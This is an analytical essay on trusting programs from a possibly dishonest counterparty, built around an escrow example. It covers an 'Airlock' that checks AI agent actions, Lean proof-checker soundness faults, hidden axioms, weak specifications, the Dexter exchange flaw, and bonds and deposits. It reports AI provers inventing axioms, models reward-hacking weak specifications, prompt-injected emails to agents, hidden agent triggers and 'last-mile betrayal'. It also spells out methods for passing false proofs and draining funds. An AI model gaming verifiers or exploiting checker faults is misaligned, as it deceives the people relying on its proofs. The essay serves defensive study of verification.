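| It asks for Belvedere's rating twice | 5 both times, because the Airlock recorded the first answer |
| It gets a rating of 8 for Hotel Aurora and books a night for 900 euros | Accepted |
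| It tries to send the passport to an address in an email that claims to be from the visa office | Rejected, because the address isn't the consulate's |
| It claims the fee before the visa arrives | Rejected |
| It claims the fee once the bookings and visa are in place | The Airlock pays 300 euros without asking the family |

The Airlock only checks for the required proof, which the agent hasn't provided. It doesn't need to identify the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as a prompt injection. The terms also let the agent divide the 1,100 euros left after booking Aurora between hotels however it likes.

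The ratings are a possible weak point. The Airlock returns the same rating only for the same hotel and the same evidence, so an agent that could choose the photos might keep submitting different ones until it got a 7. The example also uses schematic proofs, so it doesn't show how often a real agent would find the proofs it needs.

### What the Airlock's guarantee depends on

The main theorem relies on four assumptions:

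- **A1, sound checking.** If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true.
- **A2, coverage.** Each tool's model includes every state that can really arise while the tool is running.
- **A3, initialization and control.** The contract can start only in a state that satisfies the terms, and the control step never breaks them.
- **A4, execution integrity.** The Airlock follows its published procedure. In particular, it carries out exactly the action that it checked, at most once and before the proof expires.

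Under these assumptions, the terms hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The proof goes through the operations in order. A3 ensures that the first one begins in a state that satisfies the terms. If the operation is an action by the agent, A1 means that the statement in the action's proof is true, and A2 means that the statement covers what actually happens, so the terms hold throughout the operation. A3 ensures the same for a control step. Each later operation begins in the state where the previous one ended, so the same argument applies to it.

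A trigger hidden in the agent therefore can't make the Airlock break the terms. A dishonest party would have to attack the contract, a tool's model or the Airlock itself. The parties use remote attestation to check which Airlock software is running, so physical attacks on the processor are still a danger. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job. A refund after 30 days may satisfy the family, but it wouldn't bring back the suppliers Ben had turned away.

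### When the records don't match the world

The theorem concerns the system's state as the tools report it, so a payment can appear to be within budget even though the hotel has charged an extra fee. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add two assumptions.

*Fidelity* (A5) requires the records to describe the world correctly when the contract starts and throughout every operation. *Adequacy* (A6) requires the terms to capture what the parties wanted. If w is the actual state of the world and s is the recorded state, adequacy means that

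if s correctly describes w, and C(s) is true, then w is safe,

where "safe" stands for the protection the parties intended.

One way to keep a budget is to record the maximum cost of each payment before sending it. If the payment provider respects those limits, actual spending can't exceed the recorded total, which the terms keep below 2,000 euros. The records are then faithful even if they overstate the spending, and simple arithmetic proves them adequate.

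A hotel booking shows how one of the two assumptions can hold while the other fails. The record "the hotel confirmed the room on Monday" is faithful because it remains true even if the hotel cancels on Tuesday. But it is inadequate if the family wanted a room to be available when they arrive. In the deposit program, a false delivery report is a failure of fidelity, which is the oracle problem again. The terms are inadequate if Ben wanted working goods and the report is true but the goods are broken.

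Another assumption, isolation (A7), is that the agent can affect what the contract protects only through the Airlock. If the agent had its own access to the hotel's website, for example, it could cancel a room without submitting a proof.

Establishing all this from scratch for every contract would take a lot of work. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusable *capability modules*, such as one for payments and one for bookings, each with its own tools, models and proofs. Combining modules can cause problems, as it can with other reviewed parts. For example, a shop may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module has to allow for changes that happen when none of its own tools is running. Anyone who combines two modules must show that neither causes changes the other doesn't expect.

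### Fooling the proof checker

All these methods need a checker that accepts only correct proofs. Lean's checker, called the *kernel*, is a small part of the system, but people found several serious faults in Lean in 2026. Accepting a single false proof can make a checker useless, because once somebody proves a contradiction, every other statement follows from it, including "this program never refunds Ada without a delivery".

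Trail of Bits, a security company, used this to produce a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean can compute a result from its logical definitions, or it can compile the calculation and run it, which is faster. The two methods gave different results for a function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty.

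The company found the fault while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers corrected the memory error within about three hours and the remaining disagreement five days after the report. The first release candidate for version 4.34.0 included the repair. The fault was not in the kernel, which accepted the compiled result on trust because the proof required it to.

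### Hidden axioms

That instruction took the form of an *axiom*, a statement that a proof uses without proving it. Every proof system needs some axioms, but a dishonest author can add one that assumes what the proof is supposed to show. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the blue check marks beside a proved theorem can appear even if the theorem depends on an unfinished proof or an extra axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof uses. An ordinary proof should use at most the three standard ones. For Trail of Bits' proof, the command listed a fourth, with `native_decide` in its name.

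Some honest proofs also need axioms for compiled calculations. Axiom Math's *verify proof* warns against accepting these axioms by name alone in untrusted code, since an attacker can give a malicious axiom a matching name.

AI systems that write proofs may add axioms too. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the developers training one such system had to screen out proofs that contained invented axioms or altered the theorem they were supposed to prove. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes similar precautions in a project where more than 50 contributors settled about 22 million questions in algebra. The project allowed only a small set of axioms, banned `native_decide` and ran an additional checker on contributions.

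A clean list of axioms doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid. In January 2026, a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) described a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that listed only a standard axiom. Two tools for rechecking proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted it, but a third, comparator, did not. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) records a later fault in the kernel that allowed a proof of a contradiction with no axioms.

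### Faults in the kernel

Lean's documentation recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from someone who may be malicious. Ben writes the theorem himself in a separate file. Comparator builds Ada's proof in an isolated environment, because building Lean code can run any program she has put in it. It then checks the proof with the kernel and confirms that it proves Ben's theorem. If the kernel is faulty, comparator can still accept a false proof.

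The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe five faults that let a malicious author prove anything. In the table, nanoda and lean4lean are checkers that other people wrote.

| Fault | Found by | Fixed in | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepted a definition containing a variable that had no meaning there | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.32.1 (22 July) | Comparator was not affected |
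| The kernel didn't check certain unused parts of a type definition | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | 4.32.2 (28 July) | The fault affected comparator but not nanoda |
| The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | OpenAI's internal models | 4.34.0 (14 September) | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| A check gave the answer "no" when it should have rejected the input | OpenAI's internal models | 4.34.0 | Nanoda had the same fault, but lean4lean probably did not |
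| A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | OpenAI's internal models | 4.34.0 | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected |

The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (August 2026) list another kernel fault that affected comparator users. Some of these faults had been present for several versions. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* found the comparison fault in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0.

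### Independent checkers

Ben can get more protection by running several checkers written by different people, but the checkers can still share mistakes, as human reviewers can. Kumar's discovery began with a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account by Lean's developers, who published a repair an hour after receiving a report of the fault. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated fault. One part of the proof exploited both faults, because the official kernel failed to inspect it and the old nanoda wrongly accepted it. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because that part of its code was adapted from the kernel's.

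Using a second checker still made the attack harder, because a false proof needed a separate fault in each program to pass. The current version of nanoda rejected the false proof. Ben should therefore use up-to-date versions of at least two checkers that don't share code.

He would also have better evidence of bad faith than a flaw in ordinary source code usually provides. According to the Lean Language Reference, exploiting the three faults that OpenAI's models found requires deliberately constructed input. Ada couldn't plausibly present a proof that exploited one of them as a mistake of her own, like Dunphy's missing "&". But if an AI model had written the proof, she could claim that the model had exploited the fault without her knowledge.

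## How can a proof hold while the promise is escapable?

A correct proof shows only that Ada's program meets the specification. If the specification permits an escape, she can prove her program correct and still take her money back.

### A withdrawal on day 29

Suppose Ada offers to prove the following property:

*If someone makes a successful claim after day 30 and the Recorder has reported no delivery, Ben receives the whole balance.*

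This reads like a summary of the deal, and the twelve-line program satisfies it. So does a version with one more function:

```
withdraw(sender, day):
    if sender is Ada and day is 29 and balance is 100:
        balance = 0
        pay(Ada, 100)
```

Ada withdraws her 100 units on day 29. When Ben calls `settle` on day 31, it pays him the whole balance, which is now 0.

The property covers only claims after day 30, but Ben needs one that covers every call. Let b be the balance before a call and b′ the balance after it. He could require that whenever b is 100, one of these statements is true:

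1. b′ is also 100.
2. It is after day 30, `delivered` is true, and the call pays Ada 100.
3. It is after day 30, `delivered` is false, and the call pays Ben 100.

Ada has to prove this for each part of the program. `deposit` does nothing if the balance is already 100, and `record_delivery` never changes the balance. `settle` lowers it only after day 30, when it makes one of the two permitted payments. But `withdraw` lowers it on day 29, so Ada would have to prove that 29 is greater than 30. She can't, so Ben rejects the program.

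This property is much stronger, but it still leaves gaps. Each change in the table satisfies it and cheats Ben anyway.

| Ada's change | Why the property still holds | What Ben should also require |
|---|---|---|
| A new function lets Ada set `delivered` to true | It doesn't restrict who can report a delivery | `delivered` is true only if the Recorder reported a delivery by day 30 |
| A new function pays Ada 100 but leaves `balance` at 100 | It concerns the number that the program stores, not the money it holds | `balance` always equals the money received minus the money paid |
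| `settle` never pays anyone | The balance stays at 100 for ever | After day 30, any call to `settle` lowers a balance of 100 to 0 |

Small differences in the wording of the requirement matter. If Ben required only that `delivered` can't *become* true without a report, Ada could start the program with `delivered` already true.

### What a specification can leave out

The day-29 withdrawal works because the first property doesn't mention withdrawals. One remedy is to forbid whatever the specification doesn't mention. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (Bräm, 2021) describes a way to specify contracts in terms of resources and transfers, which excludes typical errors by default. If the 100 units can leave only through a listed transfer, Ada has to list the withdrawal where Ben can see it.

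A specification can also mention a power without limiting it. Ada might prove that only the administrator can change the deadline, but if she is the administrator, she can move it to day 10,000. *Specification is Law*, a 2022 proposal for Ethereum, would let developers replace a contract's code only if the new code meets a specification that never changes. That would prevent many abuses, but if the specification were the weak property above, Ada could publish the honest twelve lines and add `withdraw` later. Even if Ben had read the original code carefully, he would be relying on the specification to limit later changes.

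Some theorems are true only because their conditions can never be met. Suppose Ada proves that Ben receives 100 units if he makes a claim after day 30 with the Recorder's authorization. If her definition of "authorization" requires the Recorder to send the call, Ben can never make such a claim, and the theorem is true whatever the program does. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a real example in a collection of mathematical problems. A theorem assumed that a sequence had no shorter period, but under the definition it used, it was easy to prove in Lean that the sequence did have one. The assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

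Familiar terms may have unfamiliar meanings. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. Suppose a specification requires that

paid_to_ben − 100 = 0.

Most readers would take this statement to mean that Ben gets exactly 100 units. In Lean, if the amounts are natural numbers, it is also true when he gets nothing.

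Finally, a specification may give the right result in ordinary cases but the wrong one in a case its author didn't consider, such as two names that refer to the same account.

### A verified exchange that anyone could empty

This happened to Dexter, an exchange on the Tezos blockchain where people traded tokens for tez, the network's currency. The company camlCase launched it in September 2020 after a security audit, extensive automated testing and a machine-checked proof by Nomadic Labs, a software company that works on Tezos. Different people wrote the specification, the code and most of the proof, so that each group would check the others' work. They turned a plain-language description into a 775-line formal specification.

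The proof covered each call's immediate effects, including the records it updated and the transfers it requested. It didn't cover what happened when other contracts carried out those transfers, or the effect of several calls in sequence. Nomadic Labs also warned that nobody had proved that the specification prevented theft.

In February 2021 the company found a flaw in the function that sells tokens to Dexter. According to Nomadic Labs' *A technical description of the Dexter flaw* (2021), the caller could name the owner of the tokens, and nothing stopped them from naming Dexter itself. Suppose Dexter holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000 tez:

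1. An attacker asks to sell 1,000 tokens and names Dexter as their owner.
2. Dexter calculates the price as if it were about to hold 2,000 tokens. To keep the product of its two holdings the same, it pays the attacker about 500 tez.
3. It asks the token contract to move 1,000 tokens from Dexter to Dexter. The token contract agrees, because a caller may always spend its own tokens.
4. Dexter still has 1,000 tokens, but it has lost half its tez.

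Nomadic Labs' *Dexter Flaw Discovered; Funds are Safe* (2021) explains that rescuers used the flaw to take the money out before a thief could, then returned it to its owners. The proof was correct because the specification also permitted the trade that exploited the flaw. The verification was still useful because it had exposed missing checks in the code, as well as functions that wrongly accepted orders exactly on their deadline.

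A theorem about what attackers can gain from a whole sequence of actions would have been more likely to expose the flaw. Bankless' *TamaSwap Debuts as a Formally Verified, Fully Onchain DEX* describes a newer exchange whose Lean proof covers every sequence of actions. The exchange is "provably unhackable", as its developer calls it, only if the theorem accounts for everything users could lose.

### Earlier and later failures

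Researchers had already shown that a verified system's specification can omit important behavior. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues of three verified distributed systems. One of them, IronFleet, ignored duplicate requests so that each request took effect only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification. In a payment program, the same change could charge someone twice. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified systems.

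AI agents have made similar mistakes. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. The software passed 49,280 proof checks. One program implemented FrodoKEM, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers, which comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The proofs still passed because they showed only that the program wouldn't fail while running, for example by reading outside its memory. The code also passed the tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for larger sizes exposed the mistake.

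In another of Philipp's programs, which makes secure connections between computers, the agent put two inputs in the wrong order when it calculated the encryption keys. Again every proof passed, and the error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with standard software. In both cases, nobody had set the prover to check the property that failed.

### How common are flawed specifications?

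*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a human-written formal specification. Three AI systems wrote specifications from the descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the human-written ones. In a separate task, the systems wrote programs and tried to prove that they met the human-written specifications.

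The audit found 80 of the 161 official specifications to be flawed, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. In 21 cases, the specification described the wrong task. Another 48 contained mistakes in how the author had expressed the requirement in Lean, including 12 with missing brackets. To see how brackets can matter, suppose Ada's specification contains the line

held ∧ undelivered → ben_paid,

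where ∧ means "and" and → means "if ... then". Ben might read this as "the money stays in the program, and if there is no delivery, Ben gets paid". But Lean groups the first two terms together: "if the money stays in the program and there is no delivery, Ben gets paid". If Ada withdraws the money early, the condition is false and the whole statement is true.

The AI systems still proved programs correct against many of the flawed specifications. The table covers 81 entries, because one further problem relied on a faulty definition. Sosso and colleagues judged from the type of flaw that 17 of the 81 weakened the requirement.

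| AI system | Programs certified where the flaw weakened the requirement (17 entries) | Programs certified on the other flawed entries (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 16 |

Some of these programs may do the right thing, since a weak specification permits good programs as well as bad ones, but Ben can't tell from the proofs which ones do. People often discover that a specification requires too much or contradicts itself when they try to prove a program correct, whereas a specification that requires too little makes the proof easier.

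When a program is larger, whoever writes its specification has more to forget. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) took 500 real software problems and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write a formal specification for each. AI auditors accepted only 56 percent of the specifications. The rejected ones usually described some of the required behaviour correctly but left the rest unconstrained. Claude fixed 85 percent of the problems without a specification. Writing its own didn't improve this, but a correct one supplied by the researchers raised it to 95 percent.

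### From accidents to deliberate omissions

These flaws were accidental, so, as with flaws in code, their frequency doesn't show how often Ben would miss one that Ada had planned. Half of CLEVER's specifications were flawed, but far fewer had the kind of flaw that would help Ada. CLEVER's team also had no money at stake when they reviewed their work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, found that research on verification systems had not tested them against deliberate attacks.

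Since experts make such mistakes too, Ada could pass off a planned omission as an accident. She may not have to design the escape herself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes models that learned to satisfy weak specifications without doing the intended task, because their training rewarded them for passing verification. If Ada gave such a model a weak specification, it might write a program with an escape she hadn't asked for.

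In the closest experiment to a planted omission, Agrawal (2026, *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*) removed one requirement from each of a set of specifications. Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote 48 programs from the weakened versions. Of these, 42 passed verification, but only 14 still passed after Agrawal restored the missing requirement. The removals were often drastic, and some left nothing to define the correct output, whereas Ada would probably leave out something smaller.

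### Looking for results that nobody wants

Ben can look for the worst program that would satisfy the specification. Agrawal tested how well AI models do this on 12 tasks. The models could see the real task and knew that the specification was missing something. In 59 percent of trials, they found a program that satisfied the weakened specification but gave a wrong answer. The figure fell to 27 percent when the models received feedback from the verifier and from ordinary tests between attempts, apparently because the feedback encouraged them to correct the program instead of exploiting the gap. This difference didn't appear with two other verification languages. Ben should still tell the model that he wants a bad program, and save any that it finds.

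Even one bad result can help someone repair a specification. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that learned the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, then proved in Lean the lowest cost at which a player could win. In two of six runs, the proved answer was wrong for the real game because the system had learned the rules incorrectly. When told only that a lower-cost win existed, the system revised the rules and proved the correct answer both times.

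DafnyCert, a tool built by Silva and colleagues, looks for gaps more systematically. It first tries to prove that the specification allows no more than one result for each input. If this fails, it makes small changes to the program until it finds a version that still passes verification but gives a different result. For example, one function was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the calculation with "0", and the verifier accepted it. In one benchmark, 70 percent of the single-function specifications labelled "strong" allowed more than one result.

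If applied to a whole sequence of calls, this test would expose the flaw in Ada's first property, which lets the same deposit end with Ben receiving either 100 units or nothing. But a specification can permit only one result and still be unacceptable. "Always refund Ada" would pass the test, and Dexter's specification, which stated what the contract should do with each input, probably would too.

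### Testing that bad programs fail

Ben can also break the program on purpose and check that the verifier rejects it. *The Move Prover quality assurance of formal verification*, by the security company CertiK, describes adding a bug to a contract the company had just verified. The prover accepted the faulty version, which revealed a mistake in the specification.

Automated tools for this usually make small changes to existing lines, such as replacing "<" with "≤". They are good at finding missing edge cases but unlikely to add a new function like `withdraw`. Ben should therefore list the escapes he fears most, add each one to the program and check that the proof then fails. He could start with the day-29 withdrawal and the three changes in the earlier table.

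Empty theorems need a different test, because an impossible condition makes every program pass. DafnyCert adds a plainly false statement to the end of the proof. If the verifier can prove it, the assumptions must contradict each other. If it can't, the assumptions may still be contradictory, because the verifier might have missed the contradiction. It is more convincing to give a concrete case that meets the assumptions. Ada could show that her theorem applies when she deposits 100 units on day 1, nobody reports a delivery and Ben makes a claim on day 31.

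Automated checks of this sort are practical to use widely. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran theirs on about 10,000 problems from various versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 issues that a machine could confirm, including empty theorems and statements with counterexamples.

### Who should write the specification?

If Ben writes the specification, Ada can't plant an omission in it, but she can still look for an accidental one. Ben may also forget something an experienced author would include. It would be safer for each to write a specification separately and then try to prove the two are equivalent. If the attempt fails, they can find where their versions differ and discuss it before either relies on the deal.

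The CLEVER audit supports this approach. GPT-5.4 identified 72 of the 81 flawed entries by comparing the official specification with its own, but only 41 by trying to prove a program correct. It also wrongly criticized 8 of the 80 sound entries, so some disagreements would waste Ben's time. Two specifications can also share a mistake, as happened several times in the audit. And CLEVER's test counts any two specifications as equivalent if no program could satisfy either, so Ben should check that at least one program satisfies each version.

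If he can't read formal specifications, he could ask someone independent to translate Ada's specification into ordinary language. The translator shouldn't see her explanation first, or they may repeat what she meant it to require instead of what it does require. A translation can't replace a proof. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues gave Claude structured English specifications, 97.8 percent of its solutions passed the standard tests, but only 80 percent passed a closer audit.

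A translation also makes omissions hard to notice, because it contains no sentence about a missing rule. Dexter had a thorough plain-language specification and still had the flaw. Ben will learn more by asking the translator specific questions, such as on which days money can leave the program, who can make it leave, and what happens if two of the named accounts are the same. Asking the first question about Ada's first property would show that it lets money leave on any day.

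## How can a counterparty limit the harm of a decoy it misses?

Some decoys will pass every check Ben can run. He can still arrange the deal so that a missed decoy benefits Ada less or harms him less, and several such arrangements work even if nobody finds the hidden flaw.

### Deposits that a cheat loses

Suppose a decoy passes Ben's inspection four times in five. With the original payoffs, it earns Ada 4.2 on average, while an honest program earns her 3. Ben can ask her for a separate deposit, which she loses if he catches a decoy. Because he catches one in five, a deposit of 6 lowers the decoy's average payoff by 1.2, to the same 3 she would earn with an honest program. With any larger deposit, she earns more on average with the honest program.

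If a successful decoy earns T and passes with probability q, the deposit must be at least

((T − 1)q − 2) / (1 − q).

| Share of decoys that pass | Deposit needed if cheating earns 5 | Deposit needed if cheating earns 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 45 |
| 80% | 6 | 186 |
| 90% | 16 | 421 |
| 95% | 36 | 891 |
| 99% | 196 | 4,651 |

The deposit needed to deter a cheat grows quickly as a decoy becomes more likely to pass, because the cheat is less likely to lose the deposit. If a decoy always passes, its author never loses the deposit, so no amount would deter them.

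Ben can do better if Ada also loses the deposit when she uses an escape. Suppose half of all escapes are discovered after someone uses them. Ada then loses the deposit 60 percent of the time, and a deposit of 2 is enough. With a deposit of 3, Ben could also recover his full loss whenever he proved that she had used an escape. He only has to show that the money went to the wrong person, whether through a hidden trigger, a tampered compiler or replaced code. But he can't claim if there was a false report that the goods arrived, or if the terms allowed what Ada did.

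False alarms make deposits harder to use. If Ben wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest programs and keeps their authors' deposits, the deposit has to rise from 6 to about 8.7. If he rejects honest programs as often as decoys, no deposit helps, because honest and cheating authors then lose the same amount on average. He can rarely prove intent, so he can't avoid this by keeping deposits only from authors who meant to cheat.

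### Who holds the deposit?

If Ada writes the program that holds the forfeitable deposit, that program may be a decoy too. She could take back the 100 units and the extra deposit through the same hidden function. Ciliberto and colleagues leave deposits and insurance as an open question and note that an automatic remedy needs the same analysis as any other tool.

The deposit therefore needs a holder that is easier to check than Ada's program. The holder could be an escrow company or a simple, widely used contract that neither party can change. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that AI agents put up a bond before they take on high-consequence tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. Ben would then depend on the overseer's judgement, which Ada might try to manipulate.

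An AI agent may also have little money to put up. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could instead pledge computing time, their reputation or payment they have earned but not yet received. It doesn't work out how to enforce these pledges.

### Deposits for agents from different organizations

Two 2026 proposals describe the enforcement in more detail. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a company that provides an AI agent to back its promises with money, such as a promise that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list.

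1. The company puts money into a smart contract, which records the payout and a fingerprint of the rule. The company can't change the rule afterwards.
2. Software around the agent records each action. After every record, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the whole history so far.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and puts up a bond.
4. An independent verifier checks the company's records against the fingerprints and applies the rule. If the agent broke it, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the company keeps the bond.

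The company has three days to produce its records. If they are missing or don't match, the user wins.

Hua and colleagues tested the system on three sets of agent tasks. It detected a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8 percent when the agents' software recorded permissions and sensitive actions in a structured form. The false alarm rate was about 7 percent in both cases.

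The design assumes that the company installs the recording software honestly and that the verifier follows the rules. It protects users from an agent that misbehaves, including one that tries to alter its records, but not from a company that tampers with the recorder. The reserve can also run out. In one example, it holds 1 ether and each payout is 0.1 ether, so it can cover ten claims. If a trigger went off in a thousand sessions at once, the other 990 users would have to wait until the company added money, and a dishonest company might never do so.

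*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that limits harm by letting an agent act only when a bond covers the most the action could cost, plus everything still at risk from earlier actions. If an agent deletes too much of a customer's database, the system first restores a backup and then pays for whatever loss remains. It calculates the payment automatically only if the infrastructure provider has signed the evidence or anyone can check it from public data. An arbitrator handles claims that rest on the agent operator's own records.

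In simulated database failures, adding a blockchain escrow to permissions and local repair reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well, so the blockchain helps only if the parties can't agree on someone they trust to hold the funds. The design doesn't cover leaked data, irreversible transfers or damage to reputation, because nobody can reliably measure or repair these.

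Someone also has to watch for false automatic claims. A claim succeeds unless somebody disputes it within a set period. The claimant and the disputer each post a bond, and the loser's bond goes to the winner. If both bonds are 10 and checking a claim costs 1, disputing pays only if the watcher is at least 55 percent sure that the claim is false. If the bonds are 1 and checking costs 2, the watcher loses money even when certain. Strangers are therefore unlikely to watch over a small deal like Ada and Ben's.

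### Exchange in small steps

Ada and Ben could also divide the deal so that neither risks much at any time. Suppose they split it into ten equal parts, each with a tenth of the original payoffs, and Ben stops cooperating as soon as Ada cheats. If she cheats in the first part, she earns 1.4 in total. Her best plan is to wait until the last part to cheat, which earns her 3.2 in total, 0.2 more than honesty. In an undivided deal, a decoy that Ben missed would earn her 2 more than honesty. Ben loses at most 0.3 instead of 3.

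But if Ben expects her to cheat in the last part, he will refuse that part. She then has nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier part, so the whole deal can fail. A small forfeitable deposit prevents this. If she is certain to lose it when she cheats, a deposit of 0.2 is enough to remove her gain.

If an exchange is split into parts, the later parts shouldn't be worth more than the earlier ones. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then cheats when the stakes are highest. If six deliveries are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, the last is worth more than the other five together. A decoy whose trigger depends on the amount could make the first five deliveries correctly and cheat on the last.

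Small steps limit Ben's loss from any kind of decoy, including one that relies on false inputs, as long as he notices the damage before the next step. They do less to limit Ada's gain if she uses the same decoy against many people, since cheating 1,000 counterparties out of 10 units each earns her 10,000.

Some acts can't be divided, and others can't be undone. Ada can deliver flour in ten batches, and Ben can turn away only enough suppliers to make room for the next batch, but she can't deliver a tenth of a machine that he needs whole. No one can take back a secret after revealing it, or restore a warhead's credibility as evidence after destroying it. In such cases Ben has to rely on a deposit, better checks or a say in how the program is written.

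### Who should write the code?

If Ben writes the program, Ada can't hide an escape in its source. But she has to check whether he has hidden something, such as a way to collect her 100 units after she has delivered. This arrangement makes sense when only one side has much to lose.

If Ada and Ben write the program together, each can question every line, although either could still propose a harmless-looking change that contains a flaw. They could instead write separate versions and release the money only when both versions agree. An escape in Ada's version would then be useless unless Ben's had one too. However, she could make her version block payment to him, so they would need someone to settle disagreements.

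A template from a third party removes most opportunities for both of them, as long as neither has influenced its author. None of these choices protects Ben from a tampered compiler, a later change to the code or a bribed Recorder.

### Building an inspection device together

The United Kingdom and Norway tried joint authorship in a harder case, the inspection of nuclear warheads. From 2007 they worked on an information barrier, which checks a sealed container for radioactive material without revealing the measurements. Their paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), describes how they agreed on one design and each built a prototype. The device showed a green light if it detected the declared material and a red light if it didn't, then deleted its data. Because the inspectors saw only a light, both sides needed to understand the device's design.

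The device consisted of standard parts in separate modules. Before an inspection, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, and they could then take the original away and examine it. After the inspection, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

In June 2009 the two countries tested the prototypes at a mock dismantling site in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain sent the inspectors. The "weapon" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The device gave the correct answer all four times, but the inspectors only pretended to authenticate the equipment the host had supplied. According to a UK Government (2012) presentation, the host in a 2010 exercise in Britain was to supply and operate the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection.

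MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain how random selection could work. This was a separate proposal from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States:

1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host checks several copies to make sure that they won't reveal secrets.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares.
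4. The two sides test the chosen copy together and use it.

Suppose there are ten copies and the inspectors always recognize a tampered one when they take it apart. If they take one home, the host's best plan is to tamper with five, which gives it a 28 percent chance that the inspectors use a bad copy and examine a good one. If they take three home, the host's best plan is to tamper with two, and its chance of success falls to 13 percent.

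Random selection catches tampering with individual copies but not a flaw in the shared design, because every copy has it. The inspectors also have to guard the chosen copy, in a building the host controls, until they use it. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, but the author of a decoy is not.

The method adds little for a program on a blockchain, where Ben can compare the code directly. It would be more useful if Ada had to supply hardware.

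Britain and Norway later tested their device on plutonium, having started with cobalt. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. The researchers also wrote the software twice, once in a compiled language and once in assembly code, to see which was easier to authenticate. They concluded that joint design can help build confidence, but still regarded the device as a research tool. Authenticating equipment and then guarding it remained slow and complicated.

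They also had no solution to what they called the initialization problem. The device could confirm that a container held the right kind of plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a real warhead. In the 2010 exercise, the host wouldn't describe the container's construction, so the inspectors couldn't judge how easily it might cause a false reading. Even if the device worked exactly as claimed, they would therefore have depended on an input that the host controlled.

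### Paying people to find flaws

A *bug bounty* is a reward for reporting a flaw. Larger rewards seem to attract useful reports. Wang, Banchio and colleagues found in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) that Google received more reports of high-value bugs after it raised its rewards by up to 200 percent in July 2024. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a model in which honest researchers and criminals race to find the same bugs. In that model, a higher reward for severe bugs makes the researchers more likely to win.

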